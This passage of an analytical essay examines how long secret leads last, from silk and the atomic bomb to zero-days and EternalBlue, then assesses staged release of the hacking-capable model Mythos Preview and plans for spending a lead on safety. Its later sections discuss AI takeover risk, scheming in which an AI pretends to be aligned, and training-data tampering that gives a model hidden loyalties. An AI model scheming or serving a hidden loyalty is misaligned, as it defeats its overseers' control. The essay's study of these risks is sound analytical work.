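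If the two samples are comparable, firms in the 1970s and 1980s learned a competitor's secret in about a year, then took over two more years to bring out their own product. Someone attacking an AI system can skip most of that second stage because they don't have to build a factory or win customers.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds slower diffusion. It traces ideas through citations and measures the most common delay. The delay between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, while ideas from universities took about three years. But a citation appears only after the second firm has used the idea in its own work and published the result. A developer needs to know when an outsider first has the information, and Mansfield's figures are closer to that.

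### Secret code-making and code-breaking

A secret method of attack resembles a flaw in an AI overseer more closely than a bomber or a commercial product does. Cryptography has two well-documented examples of secret methods, although one is a method of protection.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found a practical version in 1973 and a related method for agreeing on a key in 1974, respectively. American academics who knew nothing of this work later found the same methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's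 in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced Cocks's as RSA in 1977.

GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the basic idea, four for Cocks's system and two for Williamson's. It kept its papers completely secret for 27 years, until 1997, but this gave it a lead of six years at most. Other people had the same problem and the same mathematics, and they solved it independently.

Differential cryptanalysis is an attack in which a code-breaker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences affect the encrypted versions, which can reveal information about the key. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard, and found that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it. They strengthened the cipher against the attack and, at the NSA's request, didn't explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir,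 working in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

That lead lasted at least 16 years. Its owners, unlike the electricity company, could protect a system without revealing the attack. The Data Encryption Standard held up well when Biham and Shamir tested it, and many organisations had benefited from this defence without knowing about it. Ciphers by designers who didn't know the secret did worse, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had introduced only a few years earlier. Even this long secret had at least three independent discoverers, which matters because AI companies are again withholding new code-breaking methods in December 2026.

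### How long software flaws stay secret

Software flaws provide the largest set of cases. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's supplier doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies keep collections of zero-days and of exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is counting on nobody else finding it.

For their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection that a group of exploit developers let them see, which Ablon said in a talk contained 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). An exploit typically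 took 22 days to develop, so the developers could hope to use it for a hundred times as long as it took to produce.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given collection within a year, and less than 1 per cent within the first ninety days. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* describes the odds of two hackers finding the same flaw as slim.

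Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disputed the long lifetimes. He told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. He also said that the security industry had grown quickly in the previous five years, so flaws from 2002 may have lasted longer than newer ones. Some of the difference could be because his firm sells flaws in popular software, which more people search.

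The RAND figures aren't fully consistent either. A constant discovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year would give flaws an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9. Herr, Ablon and colleagues warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rediscovery rate can vary considerably with the length of the period examined. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues faced similar uncertainty in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, when they helped the Marine Corps estimate the lifetime costs of its cyber weapons.

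Suppose the electricity company's own red team finds a flaw in the overseer today and the company needs four months to replace it. If the average life of a secret flaw is m years and the risk of exposure is constant, the chance that someone else exposes it within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

The table compares the three estimates. The last column assumes ten flaws, each exposed independently of the others.

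| Estimate | Chance within four months, one flaw | Chance within four months, at least one of ten flaws |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year | 2% | 18% |
| RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 5% | 38% |
| Exodus's average life of one year | 28% | 96% |

If RAND's estimate is right, a company that accepts a 5 per cent risk could just about keep quiet about one flaw for four months. With ten flaws, the risk would exceed 5 per cent over that period on every estimate.

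Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study counts flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about flaws that a hostile agency finds and keeps. Such an agency wouldn't announce its discovery, so the real rate of rediscovery could be higher than these figures. It could also be lower for any one enemy, because most people who publish flaws are not enemies.

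All of this evidence comes from people who searched largely by hand. If attackers everywhere use the same few AI models, their tools will no longer differ much and they will find the same flaws more often, so a flaw would stay secret for less time. But the company's red team could use the same models and would be more likely to find the attackers' flaws first. This partly answers Wei Dai's worry that testers and attackers with different skills find different flaws.

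### EternalBlue

An agency can also lose exclusive use of a flaw through theft, even if nobody has rediscovered it. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

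WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, began spreading on 12 May using EternalBlue. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. The attack came 28 days after the exploit was published and 59 days after the release of a fix that many users had not installed. In late June, more than three months after the fix, another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did even more damage.

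The agency may have lost part of its lead before the theft became public. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that Chinese hackers had used a version of another tool from the same leak since March 2016. They may have reconstructed it after recording an American attack. Each use of a secret attack gives the victim a chance to learn how it works, so an attack used every day is harder to keep secret than one held in reserve.

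### How far the comparison holds

Most of the cases are collected here, with the event that ended each lead.

| Case | How long the lead lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Silk | More than 2,000 years | Captured silkworm eggs and workers |
| Porcelain | About 1,100 years | Europeans mastered the technique |
| British use of radar | About 9 months | Germany adapted its own radar |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | A Soviet crash programme, helped by spies |
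| Fusion bomb | 9 months or 3 years | Soviet tests of two different designs |
| Stealth aircraft | Nearly 20 years | Better air defences |
| New products, 1967–86 | 3.4 years on average | Competitors entered the market |
| Public-key cryptography | 2 to 6 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | At least 16 years | Independent discovery |
| Zero-day flaws | 6.9 years on average (RAND) or 1 year (Exodus) | Public disclosure |
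| EternalBlue | More than 5 years | Theft and publication |

An average of these durations would be misleading. Historians seldom write about leads that a rival erased within weeks, which makes the list look too favourable to leaders. The list also leaves out secrets that are still secret, which biases it the other way. Differential cryptanalysis might be missing from the table today if Biham and Shamir had chosen another subject. About 40 per cent of the flaws in the RAND collection were still not public when Ablon and Bogart studied them, so their average has to allow for lifetimes that had not ended.

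Some of the long leads lasted because there was little competition. The Soviet Union collapsed before it could respond to stealth aircraft. Few mathematicians outside government worked on code-breaking in 1974, and the subject grew rapidly after the Data Encryption Standard gave them a cipher to attack. When a capable rival was already working on the same technology, the lead usually lasted between one month and five years. AI developers already face such rivals. Gray Swan's contests alone have attracted more than 4,500 people who try to break AI models, and several states and companies are racing to build better ones.

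A monopoly may also be of little use while it lasts, and people still argue about how useful the American atomic monopoly was. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann wanted the United States to threaten or launch an attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, participants disagreed about whether this could have worked. One thought the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and dominated the world while it built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought it had good air defences and would probably have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe.

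The sceptic has the better case for the first years of the monopoly. The United States had fewer than 100 atomic bombs as late as 1948 and would have had to deliver them in slow propeller aircraft. Those who expected the monopoly to last twenty years also had little reason to hurry. According to Brow, the bomb still served a more modest purpose by offsetting the much larger Soviet army and helping the United States stand firm when the Soviets cut off Berlin in 1948.

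A safety argument needs a lead only long enough for the developer to find and repair its own flaws. Software makes this easier because a developer can copy a better overseer to every customer in an afternoon once it has tested it, whereas the United States spent much of its four-year nuclear lead manufacturing bombs. But attackers can copy software just as easily. Although Soviet spies had described the American bomb in detail by 1945, Soviet engineers still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a bomb of their own. The makers of WannaCry needed only four weeks to launch their attack because they could download a finished exploit.

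## Has withholding attack-capable AI given defenders enough time?

The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, for its own use and warned Microsoft only after the exploit was stolen. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had an AI model that could find and exploit such flaws, and gave it to organisations that could repair them while withholding it from the public. This approach, called staged release, works only if those defenders repair enough flaws before attackers have a similar model.

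### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls that interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability in the leading models and ends when the ability is widely available.

Toner accepts much of the case for strict control. She expects AI to make very harmful attacks easier, thinks some people will attempt them, and agrees that one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of models that enable such attacks would fail and would damage freedom.

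Toner's reason is that a rule about the most advanced models only has to cover a few developers with enormous computing clusters. A rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year, because the cost of reproducing the ability keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch only enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

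She would therefore use the delay to prepare. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks to expect, and software firms could build the best models into defensive tools before attackers have equivalent ones. Some of the work, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic, needs no AI.

Toner supports restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including keeping new models closed for months or years. Better forecasts also lengthen it because preparation can start sooner.

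She doesn't promise this will be enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools, but none adapting to machines more capable than humans.

### How long the lead lasted

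Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that came out later in April, was about three months ahead. Early comparisons had found the two models equal, partly because some testers had used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks.

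A model that is seven months ahead of trend is not necessarily seven months ahead of any particular competitor. If competitors had kept to the trend, closed models would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026, and open-weight models, which trail closed ones by four to seven months, would have matched it between March and June 2027. On most measures, competitors moved faster than that.

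| Event | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker closed model | about two weeks |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | nine weeks |
| Moonshot introduces Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to complete the simulated attack The Last Ones | just over three months |
| Z.ai's planned download date for GLM-5.3, which builds complete attacks | nearly five months |
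| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index | had not happened by October |

Anthropic's lead over other developers was therefore very short, while defenders' lead over people who rely on open-weight models lasted at least three months and perhaps more than six. Those longer figures assume that the safeguards on closed models hold. Claude Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic set it up to pass some requests to a weaker model. When OpenAI later made another large jump with GPT-5.6 Sol, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled who could use models with that level of hacking skill.

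The electricity company needs four months to replace its overseer. If it had started on the day of Anthropic's announcement, it would have finished about three weeks before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. But the company was not a Glasswing partner, so it may have had to wait until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June to search for flaws with a model of this class. That would have left it only 80 days before the planned release.

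### What defenders found and fixed

Organisations that could repair their own code made good use of the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, and those fixes may be the programme's main benefit.

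Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found there, and a post on the Openwall mailing list (2026) preserves some of the figures from May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
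| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Two months after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, seven out of eight reported flaws still had no known patch. Between May and November, Anthropic sent maintainers more than six new reports for every patch they produced. At about 100 patches a month, the remaining 4,458 reports would take almost four years to clear, although some will be false alarms.

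The first delay came from checking what the models had found, not from finding it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of those reviewed. In October Anthropic began offering projects regular scans, and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

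The second delay was repair. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used Claude to search their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests repair is much faster when the finder also owns the code and pays the engineers.

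Nobody knows how many of these fixes reached users. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone installs it.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, is much more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, but it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which are fewer than the patches on the dashboard. Its evidence on the quality of the reports is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports may therefore spend most of their review time on false alarms.

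VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the programme worked, since its purpose was to repair flaws before anyone exploited them.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from Mythos Preview itself. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of these flaws if someone had spent as much money on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. It had a clearer advantage in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. A defender outside Glasswing with enough money and staff could therefore have made a good start with public models.

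### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

In October, several severe flaws in widely used software became known within weeks of each other, publicly testing how fast defenders could respond. The two most alarming were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. Earlier in 2026 the foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. The flaw became its top priority only on 11 August, when the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that an attacker could use it to take over a server. The fix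 came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

The plan to keep the flaws secret until then failed in the last two days. The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Silcock (2026) reports in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that the foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack and another firm, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

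InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update. It also reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Sources disagree about how far attackers had got by then. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify the early release, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up.

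Installing fixes was also a problem for users of GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and share code. Attackers exploited one GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). In October GitLab patched two more flaws with the maximum severity score. Customers who had installed the fixes of 12 October still needed another update for the second flaw (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026), which went back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). The Alpine Linux project upgraded GitLab but discovered, after someone tried to break in, that it was still exposed through Ruby, a separate program on the same server (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via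 CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but people caused the slow repair and the leak. Silcock reports that researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build working attacks, which people had been unable to do in 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is compatible with Amazon's report, because defenders had known about the flaws for more than two months by then.

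It is much less certain that attackers used AI, or that open-weight models made October worse. Both are plausible, because GLM-5.3 had been available for some weeks and attackers moved quickly. But defenders with better AI would also find and publish many old flaws at once, and attackers have always rushed to exploit newly published flaws.

In a discussion of open models, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

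After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought predictions of disaster had been exaggerated, since the harm had so far fallen mainly on companies that run large digital services.

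A weak point in his argument is that GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had already had almost five months to prepare, during which Mozilla and others repaired thousands of flaws. The absence of a disaster in September is therefore little evidence of what would have happened in April, and it doesn't prove that the delay prevented a disaster either. A month is also a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build on a new model and victims may not notice a break-in for months.

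### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the underlying mathematics is at fault, the weaknesses have always existed, and updating software that keeps the same method cannot remove them. The companies did not name any algorithm. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

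They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

The government's warnings on 2 December were less consistent. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

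Two separate discoveries within months suggest that a third may not be far off. The companies haven't said how far apart their discoveries were, or whether they found the same weaknesses. Suppose both found the same weakness, and the second company needed at most three more months. The chance of a gap that short would be only 8 per cent if such a company takes three years on average to find the weakness, 22 per cent if it takes one year, and 63 per cent if it takes three months. A gap that short would therefore favour a short average wait but wouldn't rule out a long one.

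If finding the weakness takes one year on average, a third developer with similar models has about a 43 per cent chance of finding it by the end of June 2027. With two such developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68 per cent. Earlier secrets in cryptography lasted from two years to at least 16, but the people who rediscovered them had no access to capable AI assistants.

The PHP flaw shows how quickly others can rediscover a vulnerability. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported it 13 days later. The first two reports were not fully independent, because Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, but Wiz belongs to Google and used Google's model. In Anthropic's open-source ledger, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck suspects that other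 people are finding the flaws while the reports wait, although Anthropic may have labelled many old duplicates at once.

Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days before it published a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that Anthropic made the change because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaws. A strict 30-day limit would have expired 41 days before the PHP patch was ready, so a shorter deadline protects users only if maintainers can meet it.

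Replacing cryptography takes far longer than patching a program, because every bank, browser and device has to change. If a weakness in the cryptography lets eavesdroppers read encrypted messages, switching later won't protect messages they have already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their search for such weaknesses as a way to give defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

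### Objections to restricted access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support managed access as a way to give defenders more time, but they acknowledge that delaying a model also delays useful and even life-saving work. In this case the public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, which is a small drawback if the repairs prevented serious attacks. The safeguards on the public model still hinder legitimate users somewhat, although Anthropic relaxes some of them for security professionals who verify their identity and purpose.

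More seriously, restricted access leaves out many of the defenders who most need help. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, while hospitals, water companies and ports often have old systems and few security staff. These organisations were fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could quickly end that protection.

Anthropic has since given access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October it merged its access schemes into three tiers to reach more defenders (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI had argued for wider access from the start, with safeguards that vary by user.

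Ee and Kraprayoon think wider access is necessary but won't be enough, because a hospital also needs people who can run the tool without disrupting its work. They compare a delay that defenders don't use to China's "zero Covid" policy. The policy kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people were still unvaccinated when it ended, and a wave of deaths followed. The electricity company could be similarly unprepared when the delay ends. It benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but no Glasswing partner is looking for flaws in the company's overseer.

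Restricted access also gives power to whoever controls it. Anthropic decided which firms could repair their software first, and outsiders had to take much of its evidence on trust. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, and rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The Rupture Brief raises a similar worry about the cryptographic findings, which only two companies and the officials they consult now hold.

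Independent testing partly answers this objection. AISI tested Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models. Anthropic's ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before the details are public, so anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. But a fingerprint can't show that a finding is serious or that Anthropic chose its partners well. The cryptographic findings have no comparable public check.

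Publishing everything would remove the gatekeeper, but attackers would get the same information as defenders on the same day. A government, instead of a company, could decide who gets access. It would be more accountable to voters, but it also has spies who want working attacks, as EternalBlue shows.

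## What should developers and governments do if the lead is short?

Selected defenders had at least three months with Mythos Preview before attackers could download anything similar, and many other defenders needed longer. A developer whose lead is too short can try to lengthen it, use it for safety work, get everyone to slow down, or change its systems so that a shorter lead is enough. To test these responses, suppose Norwood, which supplies the electricity company's overseer, has become a leading American AI developer and its nearest rival is six months behind.

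### Lengthening the lead

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American developers to share information about them. Chip controls would also make distillation harder, because a follower needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively.

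In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China can't match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In its other scenario, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies into releasing models with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would profit from these controls, so its target deserves checking. By the catch-up formula, the 11-fold compute advantage that stricter controls might bring gives a 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range, if methods improve tenfold a year. For a 24-month lead, methods must improve no faster than 3.3-fold a year. Some estimates of progress at the frontier fit that rate, but most estimates for followers are higher.

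These controls would not help Norwood much in the short term, because they take years to have their full effect. They also do nothing about American rivals, which may be only weeks behind.

Attackers may also be able to download strong American models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in July to sign a letter supporting open models. Huang, whose company sells the chips that run open models, argues that these models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. If American companies release better open models, a longer lead over China will do little to protect the electricity company.

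Some critics fear that pursuing a lead speeds up the race, because a rival that sees itself falling behind may spend more and test less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Anthropic would reply that the race is already under way and that a leader can be more cautious when it is far ahead.

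Both could be right, since everyone may hurry while the gap opens and the leader may slow down afterwards. But the leader has to choose to slow down. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a developer that stopped to work on safety would let its lead shrink. A plan to lengthen the lead should therefore state when the leader will stop extending it and start using it for safety work.

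A large lead might also invite sabotage. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, threatened rivals would sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, and hoped it would deter every state from trying to dominate.

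Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It may do so once the advantage can be used in war, but a rival has the most reason to act before then. A six-month lead is less provocative than a two-year lead because the rival can still hope to catch up. An attack on Norwood's data centres would hurt the electricity company too, because Norwood could no longer train a replacement overseer.

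### Spending the lead on safety

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers how to prevent misaligned AI systems from taking control and sorts plans by how much time they assume. Several of his plans end in a handoff, in which people let AI systems manage the development of their successors.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time assumed | Safety work that fits |
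|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive research while AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort |
| C | A leading company, from its own lead | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting useful research out of the AI with limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
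| E | Nobody | None | Persuading people to take the risk seriously |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, the only plan he gives ten years, and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are personal judgements, but even the lower one exceeds the 5 per cent risk that the electricity company accepts for a much smaller disaster. He recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

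Norwood's six-month lead puts it in Plan C. In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote what they describe as a very rough draft of a roadmap for a company in this position. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it. The roadmap assumes a lead of one to 12 months and leaders who will accept major sacrifices, such as a delay of several months, to reduce the risk.

The company first prepares, until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then uses AI for as much safety research as possible, while guarding against scheming, where an AI pretends to be aligned in order to pursue other goals. Once its AI is capable enough to run AI development in principle, the company stops making it more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making it trustworthy. The company hands over to the AI last and has to keep part of its lead for afterwards, because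 the AI also needs time to proceed carefully without being overtaken.

The pause comes late because each month of it then produces more research. Larsen's 80 per cent range for how much AI will speed up AI research at that point runs from 5-fold to 100-fold. Safety research is harder to check, so it speeds up less. In one estimate, Greenblatt raises the general speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives

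5^0.6 = 2.6 and 100^0.6 = 16

If Norwood keeps one month in reserve, its five-month pause is worth between 13 months and more than six years of safety research at today's speed. The upper figure is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind as AI becomes more capable. The lower figure is about the minimum Plan B offers, before counting any help from AI.

Pausing late is also risky, because Norwood must first build a more dangerous system. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk before the pause in return for a safer handoff. They would pause earlier if the company had a large lead or could no longer control its AI.

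If Norwood uses its six-month lead to pause, it can't also rely on that lead in its safety arguments. During the pause its rivals keep improving, and so do the models that attackers can download. After five months Norwood is only one month ahead, so any safety argument that assumed a six-month lead over attackers no longer holds. Norwood should replace such arguments before the pause begins.

Attackers could also undermine the pause by tampering with the training data. This might give the AI a hidden loyalty, and the company would then hand control to an AI that serves somebody else. The roadmap suggests several protections, including security at level 5 of RAND's scale and methods for detecting scheming that might also expose hidden loyalties. It also lists doing nothing and hoping that adversaries aren't competent enough. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no higher than level 3, so Plan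 C currently depends too much on that hope.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and they expect companies to do something much less sensible in practice. As an alternative, they consider having the leader stop, let its rivals overtake it, and offer them its safety research. This would show governments that the leader is serious, but the rivals might not use the research, and few chief executives would agree to do this.

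### Slowing everyone

A company that slows down alone loses its lead, and if every company reasons this way, none of them slows down. In July 2026 staff of the leading AI companies asked for help with this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and accelerate beyond people's ability to control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" this progress.

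The signatories of the statement covered in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) want the option to slow down later, with a neutral party to verify that everyone does. Nolan points out that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Shengjia Zhao of Meta warned in a comment on the statement that a verified slowdown will work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

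OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that pacing AI development might be necessary to give society time to "harden". By September he, Amodei and Elon Musk were all calling for it. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic". Investors also have a lot to lose, because Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

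Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He argues that without a definition, supporters can promise benefits that will never appear and opponents can attack ideas that nobody holds.

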